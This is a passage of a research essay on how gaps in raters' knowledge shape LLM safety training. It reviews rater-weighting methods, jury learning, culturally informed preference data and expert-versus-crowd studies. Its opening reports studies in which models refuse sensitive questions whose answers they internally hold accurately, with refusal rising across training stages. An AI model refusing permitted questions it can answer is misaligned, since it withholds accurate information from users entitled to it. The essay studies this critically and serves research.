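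When a model refused to answer, the researchers looked at the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers just as the refusal began. They scored these hidden answers by their closeness to the national average, with 1 for an exact match. On the 29 sensitive questions, the hidden answers averaged 0.718 and the answers that models gave openly averaged 0.690. The difference is less than a tenth of a point on a four-point question, but the hidden answers scored higher in 19 of the 23 models that had been through such training. The models were therefore refusing questions on which their hidden answers were at least as accurate as the answers they gave openly.

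The comparison is imperfect because the questions models refuse may differ from the ones they answer. The researchers found further support by following OLMo-32B, an open model, through its training. It refused 9% of the sensitive questions after learning from example answers, 19% after preference training and 36% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, the accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.599 to 0.667.

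The researchers also strengthened or weakened one pattern of internal activity associated with refusal, and could move the models' refusal rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. When they removed the pattern, the models gave the answers that their hidden probabilities had favoured, which would be hard to explain if training had erased the information.

Zahraei and colleagues attributed the models' failures on 11 of the 29 questions to suppressed answers. On another nine, mostly about gender equality, the models answered readily but got the national view wrong. They did well on the remaining nine. On a broader set of 222 sensitive questions, the hidden answers no longer had an advantage on average, so the effect may be limited to a few heavily policed subjects.

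The study is also about what people in a country believe, not about recognizing insults, and developers may want some of these refusals. It didn't look at who supplied the preference data. But it shows that developers can't assume a model lacks information just because it doesn't provide it.

Models can also fail to use what they know even when they answer rather than refuse. In *Location Not Found* (2026), Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues asked 32 models questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, without naming one. In languages other than English, the models gave the American answer in 50% of their responses, although it would have been correct only about 26% of the time. Usually they added it to a correct local answer, but in 6.5% of responses it replaced the local answer. Models trained to follow instructions favoured American answers more than the versions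 from before that training.

*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most models did better when a question in English named the culture than when the question implied it only through its language, usually by more than 10 percentage points. The models must have already held much of the relevant information, since naming a culture doesn't teach them its customs.

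Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, found a similar failure that is closer to missing a harmful meaning. They compared Llama 3 before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. The original model agreed about half the time with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons and other negative things, while the chatbot agreed 8% of the time. But when the researchers asked the models to match "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", the original model matched "black" with the negative word 64% of the time and the chatbot 91%.

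The chatbot's internal activity suggested that it treated "black" as a colour in the matching task. When the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the figure dropped to 38.5%, so the chatbot could still take race into account when the wording made it obvious. When Sun and colleagues inserted activity from a prompt explicitly about race into a smaller version of Llama 3, biased matches fell from 97% to 71%. Some of the original matches may have come from ordinary colour symbolism, as in "black mood". But a chatbot that overlooks race when the wording is ambiguous could also overlook it in a coded insult.

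A developer could find out which problem a chatbot has with the remark about the banks by first asking it what accusation the remark resembles. If the chatbot doesn't know, it needs more information about the history. If it does know, the developer could put the remark in an ordinary conversation and see whether the chatbot recognizes the accusation there. A chatbot that explains the accusation when asked but agrees with the remark in conversation needs training examples in which raters who recognized the accusation marked down that kind of agreement, rather than more information about the history.

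## Weighting raters by expertise and modelling their disagreement

To collect training examples like that, a developer first has to identify the raters who recognized the accusation about the banks, which a majority vote or an average can't do. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to counting every answer equally. Some assume that a response either is harmful or isn't, and are used to estimate which raters are right. Others assume no right answer and let the developer choose whose judgment to follow. Most need a record of who gave each rating, which is part of the hidden context that standard training leaves out.

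### Scoring raters without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate people's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They were writing about mistakes in patient records, but the same steps can combine safety ratings:

1. Guess whether each response is harmful, usually from the majority vote.
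2. Compare each rater's answers with these guesses to estimate her hit rate and false-alarm rate (here, the shares of harmful and harmless responses that she flags).
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to raters with better rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

For yes-or-no labels, as Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, show, step 3 is a weighted vote. A rater's weight is

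weight = ln(hit rate / (1 − hit rate)) + ln((1 − false-alarm rate) / false-alarm rate)

A rater who is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless responses gets a weight of 4.4. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.8, and one who guesses gets 0. Two 90% raters can therefore outvote three 60% raters. If half of all responses are harmful and only the two 90% raters flag a response, it has a 96% chance of being harmful.

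This works well when some raters are careless, but it can go badly wrong when one rater knows more than the rest. Suppose five raters judge 100 responses, of which 20 are obviously harmful, 70 are harmless and 10 contain a coded insult that only one of the raters, a historian, knows. Every rater flags 18 of the obviously harmful responses and three of the harmless ones. The historian also flags nine of the coded insults, while each of the others flags one. The majority misses all ten coded insults and judges every other response correctly.

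| Labels used to score the raters | Rater | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The majority's | Historian | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 80 (15%) | 3.9 |
| The majority's | Each of the others | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | 5.1 |
| The true ones | Historian | 27 of 30 (90%) | 3 of 70 (4%) | 5.3 |
| The true ones | Each of the others | 19 of 30 (63%) | 3 of 70 (4%) | 3.7 |

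The historian is the best of the five raters, but the method ranks her worst because it compares her labels with the majority's. By that measure, she seems to raise three times as many false alarms as her colleagues, so her vote counts for less. In the next round, the method gives a response that she alone flags a 0.02% chance of being harmful, and further rounds won't correct this.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two assumptions that fail here: each rater is equally reliable on every item with the same true label, and raters' errors are independent. The four other raters are good at spotting obvious harms but rarely spot this insult, and they all miss it for the same reason. If their errors were independent, four raters with 90% hit rates would all miss a harmful response only once in 10,000 times. Here, about two-thirds of the coded insults get past all four raters,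 assuming their few flags fall at random. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge both problems in reading medical scans, where some radiologists are better at finding certain kinds of tumour and almost all of them find an advanced one.

### An answer key for the right topic

Developers can start the calculation from items with known answers instead of the majority vote. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) did this with 400 human labels when combining the answers of two AI models. In the example, an answer key that included the coded insults would give the historian the highest weight, as the bottom half of the table shows.

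Even with the corrected weights, a response that only the historian flags has just a 16% chance of being harmful, because four raters who are decent overall didn't flag it. The developer also needs separate weights for responses that aren't obviously harmful. On the 80 responses of this kind, the other four raters fail to flag 90% of the insults and don't flag 96% of the harmless responses, so the absence of a flag from them is almost no evidence either way. With rates estimated on those 80 alone, the chance rises to 70%, enough for the historian's flag to prevail.

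Like a rulebook, the key has to come from someone who knows the insult, so the developer must still decide who is qualified.

A developer can also trust the historian more from the start. In the version by Raykar and colleagues, this is like crediting her with an imaginary track record. If the developer adds 400 imaginary harmless responses, 396 of which she judged correctly, her estimated false-alarm rate falls from 15% to about 3%. Her weight then exceeds any one colleague's, but the four colleagues together still outvote her.

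A popular extension called GLAD allows for some items being harder than others. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) presents it, the chance that a rater labels an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−ability × easiness))

This model can't describe the coded insult, though it seems suited to the problem, because it gives each rater a single ability score for all items and each item a single easiness score for all raters. When both scores are positive, the rater is more likely to be right than wrong. For the historian to be usually right about the insult and her colleagues usually wrong, either she or they would need a negative ability score, and would then usually be wrong about the obvious harms too.

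There are also arguments for majority voting. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) points out that Dawid and Skene's method can lose accuracy when its assumptions are wrong, while a majority vote doesn't depend on them. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), on combining human and machine decisions, cites earlier work that found simple majorities surprisingly hard to beat consistently, even with weighting. But it also notes that agreement is a sign of truth only if individuals do better than chance, a condition that raters don't meet with the coded insult.

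### Asking raters what other people will say

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method in which each person gives her own answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the answer that turns out more popular than people predicted. It needs neither an answer key nor any record of how raters did on other items.

Their main example is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people said yes, presumably because it is a big, historic city. They expected nearly everyone to agree. The people who said no probably knew that the capital is Harrisburg, and they expected to be outnumbered. "Yes" therefore got fewer votes than predicted, and "no", the correct answer, was surprisingly popular.

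Knowledge of a coded insult often has the same structure, since people who know it tend to realize that most people don't. In the earlier example, 20% of raters know the reference and 26% of all raters flag the response. Suppose those who know predict that 25% will flag it, and the rest predict 5%. The average prediction is

0.20 × 25% + 0.80 × 5% = 9%

The actual share is nearly three times as high, so "harmful" wins with only about a quarter of the votes.

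Prelec and colleagues prove that the method picks the best answer, given the evidence people have, if respondents reason ideally and know how votes would split in each possible situation. Here, raters would need to know that 26% of them flag a response containing the insult and 10% flag one without it. Their predictions would then all fall between 10% and 26%, so the actual share would be above the average prediction when the response contains the insult and below it when it doesn't.

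Real raters who have never heard of the insult can't reason like this, and the method's results depend on what they predict instead. The rows below change the example a little at a time.

| What changes | Actually flag it | Those who know predict | The rest predict | Average prediction | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26% | 25% | 5% | 9% | Harmful |
| Those who know think nearly everyone does | 26% | 90% | 5% | 22% | Harmful |
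| The same, and the rest expect more flags | 26% | 90% | 10% | 26% | Tie |
| The rest have no idea and say 50% | 26% | 25% | 50% | 45% | Safe |
| The response is harmless, but people underestimate stray flags | 10% | 5% | 5% | 5% | Harmful |

The last row is the most worrying for developers because most of a chatbot's responses are harmless and a few raters will flag almost anything. If everyone predicts that 5% of raters will flag a harmless response and 10% do, the method calls it harmful. A developer could test the method on responses known to be harmless to find out how often this happens, then require a wider margin before overruling the majority.

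Across 490 questions with checkable answers, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge. The general-knowledge study was the only one to use Mechanical Turk workers. On 81% of its questions, the average prediction was between 40% and 60%. If safety raters also give predictions near 50%, the method will rarely improve on their majority vote.

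The test closest to the coded insult case involved the prices of modern artworks. Expensive works are rare, so people who didn't recognize one sensibly guessed low. The average art professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 piece above $30,000, but a majority of the professional panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule lowered the share of votes needed for "expensive" from 50% to about 25%.

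Asking raters how confident they are is simpler but doesn't solve the problem. People who got the Philadelphia question wrong were about as confident as those who got it right. A rater who mistakes the remark about the banks for a complaint about inherited wealth may also feel quite sure.

The method is attractive for finding knowledge gaps because the developer doesn't need to know which raters are experts. Sebastian Seung, quoted by PsyPost, calls it "elitist" because it looks for people with expert knowledge, but also democratic because nobody decides in advance who the experts are. The method can't help if nobody in the pool knows the reference.

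The method also makes little sense when there is no fact to find. Suppose 40% of raters object to a joke about a saint, and everybody predicts 30% because religious people seldom complain aloud. The method would pick "harmful", but the developer would learn only that more people are offended than raters thought. Prelec and colleagues are more optimistic and suggest using the method for artistic merit and for legal and historical disputes. That might work for a dispute about what happened. But being larger than predicted doesn't give a minority a better claim to be right about whether chatbots should joke about saints.

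Raters who care about the outcome could also cheat. Anyone who wants "harmful" to win can flag the response and predict that nobody else will. Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people partly for accurate predictions.

The surprisingly popular rule may not carry over when developers replace human raters with AI models. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), which is about combining AI models' answers, proves that under its assumptions the rule does worse on average than a majority vote.

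### Predicting each rater's answer

A developer who thinks that raters disagree about values may not want to work out a true label. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), by Aida Davani and others, trained a model to predict each rater's judgment separately. The model processes the text in one shared part and has a separate output for each rater. A historian's objections therefore shape the historian's output, even if no other rater shares them.

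Taking the majority of these predicted judgments worked as well as or better than training a model on majority labels. The separate outputs also gave better estimates of how much people would disagree about a text, which a developer could use to decide which texts to send to a human.

But the model only preserves what the historian thinks. If the developer takes a majority of the predicted judgments, she loses the vote again.

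Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, therefore let the developer choose whose predicted judgments count. Their data consisted of 107,620 social media comments, each scored for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 raters. The system works in four steps:

1. It learns to predict any rater's score for a new comment from the text, the rater's past scores and her background.
2. The developer describes a jury, for example six women and six men, or four Black jurors out of 12.
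3. The system draws many juries that fit this description from the real raters in the data, and predicts how each juror would score the comment.
4. It averages the scores within each jury and reports the median jury's result.

Jury learning's predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts one score for everybody. The standard model did worst for Black raters, at 1.12, while jury learning was off by 0.65 for them. When the researchers removed raters' identities and left only their groups, the average error rose to 0.81, so most of the improvement came from identifying individual raters.

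To see whether this would change decisions, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 people who moderate communities on Discord or Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the original data, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The juries changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The study can't show whether the new verdicts were better, and Gordon and colleagues don't claim that there is a correct jury. They want developers to choose the jury openly instead of letting it depend on who happened to sign up.

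### Who gets a seat

Gordon and colleagues mostly describe jurors by identity, but they give knowledge as one reason for choosing them. They suggest that LGBTQ people may be more informed about transphobic comments than the general public. If a dataset recorded raters' scores on a history quiz, a developer could reserve jury seats for those who passed.

In the example of the insult that one rater in five knows, jurors drawn at random would flag it 26% of the time. People who know the reference flag it 90% of the time, so reserving four of the 12 seats for them would raise the average share of the jury that flags it to 47%. A fifth reserved seat would raise that to 53%, enough for a majority. If the developer instead reserved seats for an ethnic group in which 60% know the reference, it would take ten of the 12 seats to reach 53%.

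Juries can also change with the subject of a post. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, half of the seats are fixed and the rest go to women if a post contains "#metoo", or to Black jurors if it contains "#blm". This works when a hashtag identifies the subject, but "You know which families really run the banks" has no hashtag, and a program might classify it as finance and fill the remaining seats with economists. Whoever writes the rules has to know about the antisemitic accusation to write one that recognizes it.

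The jurors' knowledge may not show up in the data either. Most raters scored only about 20 comments. If none of a historian's 20 contained a coded insult, the data contain no direct evidence that she would recognize one, and the system has to predict her response from her other scores and from the scores of similar raters.

Later research gives some reason to doubt those guesses. In the experiments described earlier, Orlikowski and colleagues found that demographics barely helped a language model predict the ratings of people whose ratings it hadn't seen. They point out that Gordon and colleagues never tested raters' identities without demographics, so the group information may have added little. They also mention a 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others in which demographics helped more than identities did, so the question isn't settled. Knowing who the raters were brought the model's predicted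 spread of ratings closer to the real one, especially for texts that raters disagreed about. For a developer, a jury of actual raters is therefore much safer than a jury of invented ones, such as "a 60-year-old South African woman".

Even actual raters aren't always consistent. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, had 19 people rate chatbot conversations in two rounds four months apart. Eleven of them contradicted themselves at least ten times. Ten is a small number, since raters answered an average of about 10,000 questions each per round. But one rater contradicted themselves 3,199 times, and a model of that person would mostly reflect their mood in one round.

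Some newer reward models account for individual raters' preferences. PAL, from 2025, describes each user as a mixture of a few typical sets of preferences, so it can adapt to a new user after seeing a few of their choices. VPL, from 2024, compresses a person's choices into a short numerical summary and uses it to predict their other choices. If only a handful of people know a reference, I expect neither a typical set nor a short summary to capture much of that knowledge.

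### Learning a country's preferences

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) works with countries instead of individuals. It starts from an existing reward model, which it calls global, and adjusts it to the preferences of PRISM's raters in one country at a time. The countries are Australia, Canada, Chile, Israel, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa. The paper leaves out the United States and Britain because it treats them as the source of majority opinion.

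The method has two parts. It first discards most comparisons in which the global model already agrees with the country's rater, because these teach nothing specific to the country. In the basic version, it keeps a pair only if the global model gives the rater's choice less than a 50% chance of winning. It then weights what is left:

weight = exp(−gap)

The gap is how much higher the global model scored the response the rater rejected than the one the rater chose. A gap of 0.3 gives a weight of about 0.75, a gap of 1.4 gives 0.25, and a gap of 3 gives 0.05. So the method identifies disagreements and then gives the strongest ones the least weight.

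Oh and colleagues have a sensible reason for this, since very large gaps often come from mistakes or bad responses. One extreme case was an answer about slicing a cheesecake that trailed off into computer code. They also don't want a country's model to learn its raters' most extreme opinions.

But a knowledge gap can also produce a large gap in scores. Suppose a Mexican rater rejects a well-written response because she recognizes an insult in it that the raters behind the global model didn't know. The better the writing, the higher the global model scores the response, and the less weight her objection gets. The method can't distinguish her objection from a rating entered by mistake.

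The table shows how often each model picked the response that a country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries. The two global models tested are OpenAssistant and Tülu 3.

| Training | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the global model as it was) | 58.6% | 62.6% |
| All of the country's comparisons | 62.1% | 62.9% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 63.0% |
| Discarding and weighting | 62.7% | 61.4% |
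| Discarding and weighting, with adjusted settings | 63.4% | 61.8% |

With OpenAssistant, the full method beat ordinary training by 1.3 points at best. Mexico gained almost seven points with the basic settings but only 2.5 with the adjusted ones. Tülu 3, the newer and larger model, gained almost nothing from weighting and got worse with the full method. The adjusted settings are the same as or close to the ones that scored best when Oh and colleagues tried a range on PRISM, so some of the improvement may come from fitting the settings to the test.

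On pairs where a country's raters disagreed with the global model, the OpenAssistant model matched the raters' choice 27% of the time after ordinary training, 18% with weighting only, and 29% with the full method and adjusted settings. Discarding without weighting raised the figure to 63%, but the model then did worse than guessing on the country's comparisons as a whole. Oh and colleagues don't treat a high score on these pairs as a success, because it may mean that a model has learned the country's outliers.

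They also decline to call these disagreements authentic cultural values. They chose the pairs only because the raters and a piece of software disagreed, and they say that finding out whether culture explains the disagreement would take ethnographic research. In one of their examples, a South African rater preferred a chatbot that said how many countries have the death penalty to one that said the number was hard to give, but people anywhere might prefer a direct answer. All the conversations were in English, so the model for Mexico learned nothing from Mexicans who talk to chatbots only in Spanish.

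### What each method rewards

The methods differ most in what makes a rater count for more.

| Method | What gives a rater more influence | Assumes a right answer? | View of disagreement it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene's, from a majority vote | Agreement with the other raters | Yes | Weak measurement |
| The same, with known answers on the topic | Knowledge, as the answer key defines it | Yes | Missing knowledge |
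| Surprisingly popular | Knowledge that most people don't expect others to have | Yes | Missing knowledge |
| A separate prediction for each rater | Nothing, until the developer combines the predictions | No | Plural values |
| Jury learning | Usually identity, though it could be knowledge | No | Plural values |
| Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization | Country first, then closeness to the global model | No | Plural values, with some protection against weak measurement |

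If a developer picks the wrong row, Dawid and Skene's method can treat a religious minority's steady objections as errors, or a jury chosen to represent the public can consist mostly of people who miss the insult. A developer can seldom tell from the ratings alone which kind of disagreement a dataset contains, so applying any of these methods to the whole dataset would be risky.

Using these methods in turn would be safer. The developer could use the surprisingly popular method to find responses that more people flag than expected, such as the remark about the banks, and then ask the raters who flagged them what they saw. If they name the old accusation, the developer can add it to the answer key for that topic and give more weight to raters who recognize other versions of it. If they say they understood the remark as everyone else did but found it more offensive, the developer needs a jury.

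## Whether better-informed raters change the outcome

Weighting and modelling use whatever ratings a developer already has. Researchers have also tried hiring raters who know more, giving ordinary raters the facts they need, training on preferences informed by local culture, and having an AI model rate from written principles. Choosing experts and informing raters can both change labels, though experts don't always flag more items. There is much less evidence about how the new labels affect models trained on them. Native speakers' ratings have slightly improved models' answers about the speakers' cultures, while the most dramatic published result relied on preferences supplied by AI models.

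### Activists and crowd workers

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) had feminist and anti-racism activists label 6,909 tweets, then gave the same tweets to workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower. The activists called 1.4% of the tweets racist and 13.1% sexist. The crowd workers, by majority vote, called 5.8% racist and 19% sexist.

The activists didn't flag more tweets than the crowd, which suggests that expertise does more than help people notice harms that others miss. It can also show that a remark is harmless, as when raters in the dialect experiment flagged fewer tweets after learning the author's likely dialect. But the activists applied a written set of tests and could skip tweets they weren't sure about, which may also have made them more cautious. The published totals don't show how many tweets only the activists flagged, so the activists could have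 caught a few coded insults that the crowd missed.

Waseem also trained classifiers on each set of labels and concluded that the activists' labels produced better classifiers. The best classifier built on a single feature had an F1 score of 91.6 out of 100 with the activists' labels and 86.5 with the crowd's. But Waseem tested each classifier on the same kind of labels it was trained on, and the activists' labels were easier to predict because the activists marked so few tweets as hateful. A program that labeled every tweet harmless would score 77.8 on the activists' labels and 70.8 on the crowd's. The classifier trained on the crowd's labels improved more on that baseline. So the choice of raters clearly changed the labels, but the study doesn't show that it produced a better classifier.

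*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) found a smaller difference between an expert and a crowd. The expert relabelled 120 TikTok items as anti-immigrant or not, without seeing the crowd's labels, and agreed with the crowd's majority on 88% of them. Agreement was 96% where the crowd had been unanimous and 72% where it had split. The expert agreed with an AI model's labels less often, on 76% of items.

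Waseem likewise found that the activists agreed much more with the crowd on tweets where all the crowd workers agreed (a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the majority vote). Waseem therefore suggests that experts should mainly review tweets on which crowd workers disagree. In the TikTok sample, the expert would then have reviewed 39 items instead of 120 and caught 11 of the 14 disagreements.

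This saves a lot of work, but it's a poor way to find references that few people know. In the earlier example, one rater in five understands an insult, and 26% of all raters flag it. If three raters see each response, all three will pass the insult 41% of the time, and in those cases no expert will see it. If no rater knows the reference, that rises to 73%. A developer who uses this method should also send experts a random sample of the responses that no rater flagged.

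### Experts and lay people in two other fields

Two 2026 studies compared expert and lay judgments of chatbot responses directly. Neither is about history or culture, so they are only analogies.

*What Users Cannot See* (2026) studied emotional support. Raters scored responses on three qualities, which the paper calls soothe, reframe and endorse. The table shows how well they agreed, where 1 is perfect. (The figures for pairs of lay raters use a slightly different statistic.)

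| Who is being compared | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| One lay rater with another | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| The average lay rating with the average expert rating | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Individual lay raters agreed with one another very little, but their average was moderately close to the experts' average. This suggests that much of their disagreement was noise that averaging removes. On the first two qualities, though, the lay average agreed with the experts much less than the experts agreed with one another. On the third quality, even the experts had trouble agreeing, so a developer who hired one of them would have received ratings that partly reflected that person's own views.

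*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) looked at advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Experts judged 22 responses perfect. Participants didn't find those responses significantly easier to act on than the imperfect ones, or feel significantly more confident acting on them. The number of responses was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Participants also answered a different question from the experts, because someone can feel confident following incomplete advice. But if a developer trained a chatbot on which advice feels easiest to follow, the experts' corrections might have little effect.

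### Telling raters more

Researchers have tried giving raters the news story behind a comment, a definition, background reading, or a chance to talk to each other.

*Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, by Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), appears to test the first idea. The researchers collected replies to Argentine newspapers' tweets during the COVID-19 pandemic and hired six native speakers of the local dialect to label 56,869 of them. One reply, "this is great, an example to others", looks harmless until the rater learns that the story is about neighbours beating to death a young man accused of stealing cars.

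However, all six raters saw the news stories. The study therefore can't show whether the stories changed any labels. What the researchers varied was the information they gave to a classifier:

| What the classifier saw | F1 for hateful replies |
|---|---|
| The reply alone | 65.5 |
| The reply and the newspaper's tweet | 69.7 |
| The reply, the tweet and the article | 68.1 |

Some improvement was almost guaranteed because the classifier had to match labels from people who had seen the stories. The gain was largest for hatred of criminals, at 17 points, probably because so many of those replies only expressed approval of something in the news. Adding the whole article helped slightly less than adding only the newspaper's tweet, so more background isn't always better, at least for software.

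Pérez and colleagues describe another study, by Xenos and others, that did compare raters who had seen the earlier conversation with raters who hadn't. The gap between the two groups' ratings shows how much a comment depends on its context. Context helped classifiers mainly on comments with large gaps. A developer could similarly measure how much judging a response depends on knowing history, by explaining possible references to half of the raters and looking for responses that the two halves rate differently.

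Definitions seem to help less unless they are detailed. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Roß, Rist and colleagues asked two groups of internet users about posts on the European refugee crisis, and showed only one group a definition of hate speech. According to Waseem, they concluded that raters need much better definitions and guidelines to label hate speech reliably. This fits the finding by Röttger and colleagues that long guidelines greatly improved agreement among raters, while a short definition had no effect.

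*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) gave student raters the original source material for every prompt, so that they could learn the local facts before judging. This removes the need to find raters who already know those facts, but it only works if someone picks the right material. For "You know which families really run the banks", someone might attach an article about banking, which may not tell raters that the sentence alludes to an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

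Discussion can give raters relevant facts that weren't provided with the text. In *Antisemitic Messages?*, Jikeli, Karali and colleagues had two raters label each tweet separately and then discuss their disagreements. Agreement, measured by kappa, rose from 0.66 to almost 1 after discussion. The raters had disagreed because one of them was tired, had overlooked part of a message or didn't understand its context. The whole team also discussed difficult tweets at weekly meetings and over time learned more about online controversies in the United States, Britain, India and elsewhere.

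This is good evidence that discussion changes labels, but weaker evidence that it makes them more accurate. A rater may change a label because the other rater explained a reference, or because the other rater was more stubborn. Recording the reason for each change would help a developer tell which happened.

Some instructions to raters could make the problem worse. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, by Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues (2023), describes an experiment in which crowd workers gave more consistent labels when researchers asked them to answer as they thought most other workers would. A historian who followed that instruction would not flag the remark about the banks, because she would know most people miss it.

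None of these studies trained one chatbot on informed ratings and another on uninformed ones. Informing raters probably changes some labels, but whether those changes affect the trained chatbot is unknown.

### The fall from 71.96% to 3.07%

*Navigating the Cultural Kaleidoscope*, by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024), reports that training Mistral 7B, a small language model, on culturally informed preferences cut its share of harmful outputs from 71.96% to 3.07%. The paper's summary describes the data as "feedback from diverse annotators".

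The two percentages come from different tests. Banerjee and colleagues used a "global" set of questions, which they asked about each of 11 cultures, and a "local" set written for one culture at a time. The first percentage is for the local questions before training, and the second is for the global questions after training. The table shows matching results for the same model with two training methods, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), both of which train directly on preferred and rejected responses.

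| Test | Before | After DPO | After ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, single questions | 71.96% | 38.67% | 2.35% |
| Global, single questions | 17.69% | 14.74% | 3.07% |
| Local, longer conversations | 19.65% | 1.60% | 0.83% |
| Global, longer conversations | 31.70% | 0.36% | 0.12% |

The model's behaviour changed. The real improvement on local questions was slightly larger than the headline figure, and the improvement on global questions was much smaller.

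It is much less clear that anybody's cultural knowledge changed it. Banerjee and colleagues built the preference data mainly like this:

1. They collected harmful questions about the 11 cultures.
2. They told two Llama models to answer each question safely and a Mistral model to answer it harmfully, and used another model, Llama Guard 2, to check that the answers were as intended.
3. For some pairs, they marked a safe answer as preferred and the harmful one as rejected.
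4. For other pairs, GPT-4 chose between two safe answers.

They also added about 6,700 harmless questions and answers from an existing collection on culture. Seven students per culture checked whether the test questions were harmful and belonged to that culture. But models wrote the answers to the harmful questions, and no person from any of the cultures chose between them.

Models also did most of the judging. GPT-4 and Llama Guard 2 classified each output as harmful or not, and four people with experience in AI safety settled disagreements. Llama Guard 2 had already helped choose the training answers, so if it failed to detect an insult, the trained model could have learned to use that insult and the test could have missed it.

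The questions seldom required much background. One was how "Arab xenophobia" stops Arabs from embracing new technology, and a model can do well on it by rejecting the premise. The results also depended heavily on the training method. With the same data, DPO raised the share of harmful answers to single global questions from 9% to 33% in another small model, Phi, while ORPO cut it to 3%. The paper is good evidence that synthetic preferences can make small models reject loaded questions, but it provides almost no evidence about better-informed raters.

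Developers still use model-written material for this purpose. *CRISP* (2026) builds a reward model for culturally proper behaviour. It drew natural responses from ten language models and had two people check 100 responses.

### Ratings from native speakers

*CARE* gives a better test, because people supplied the preferences. Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and about 31,700 responses. Nine native speakers, between two and five for each culture, scored the responses from 1 to 10 for how well they suited the culture. The researchers then used DPO to train four models on the best and worst response to each question, and tested them on 150 new questions per culture. These are the average scores before and after training:

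| Model | Chinese | Arab | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

All 12 averages rose, by a mean of about 0.4 points. Guo and colleagues also report better results than those from three to 17 times as much general preference data, so the content of the ratings probably mattered, not just the extra training. They argue that preference training helps a model much only if it already has some knowledge of the culture. Mistral's results fit that pattern, but Llama started with almost as low a score in Chinese and gained more than any other model.

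This is the best evidence here that raters' cultural knowledge can affect a trained model. But most of the questions are about customs, opinions and everyday facts, not harm. The category closest to coded language covers proverbs, slang and other aspects of language. Scores in that category rose in nine of the 12 cases and fell in three, with an average gain of only about 0.2 points. It has 30 questions per culture, so some of these changes could easily be due to chance.

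The native speakers also agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.84 for each culture. Raters usually agree far less on questions of harm. It may be easier to agree on whether an answer describes a Japanese custom correctly than on whether a joke about that custom is offensive.

### Models and written principles instead of raters

A developer might skip human raters and ask a model what people in different cultures would say. Saakyan and colleagues tested this with four models. They trained DeBERTa-Large and Gemma 3 4B on human ratings, and gave Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano only instructions. Each model had to predict, for each of the four broad groups of countries, whether most raters would call an item unsafe.

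The models outperformed a baseline that always answers "unsafe" on the chatbot conversations in DICES-990 and the posts in CREHate. They didn't do so consistently on D3CODE, the only one of the three datasets with ratings from all four groups of countries. They performed worst on countries that are secular but stress survival and countries that are traditional but stress self-expression. All four models were fairly small, so larger ones might do better, but making the trained model bigger gave no clear improvement.

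Saakyan and colleagues then gave DeBERTa and Gemma the easier task of picking out comments that only one group of countries would call unsafe. They used 485 such comments and 485 that every group considered safe. Gemma's F1 score was 0.72, only slightly above the 0.67 that flagging every comment would score on this even mix.

Even a modest classifier can save work, though. Suppose it finds 75% of the culturally sensitive comments and wrongly flags 33% of the safe ones, which would give about the same F1. If 110 of 1,000 comments were sensitive, it would flag about 376. Showing only those to raters from every group would cost 38% as much as showing them all 1,000, but would miss a quarter of the sensitive comments.

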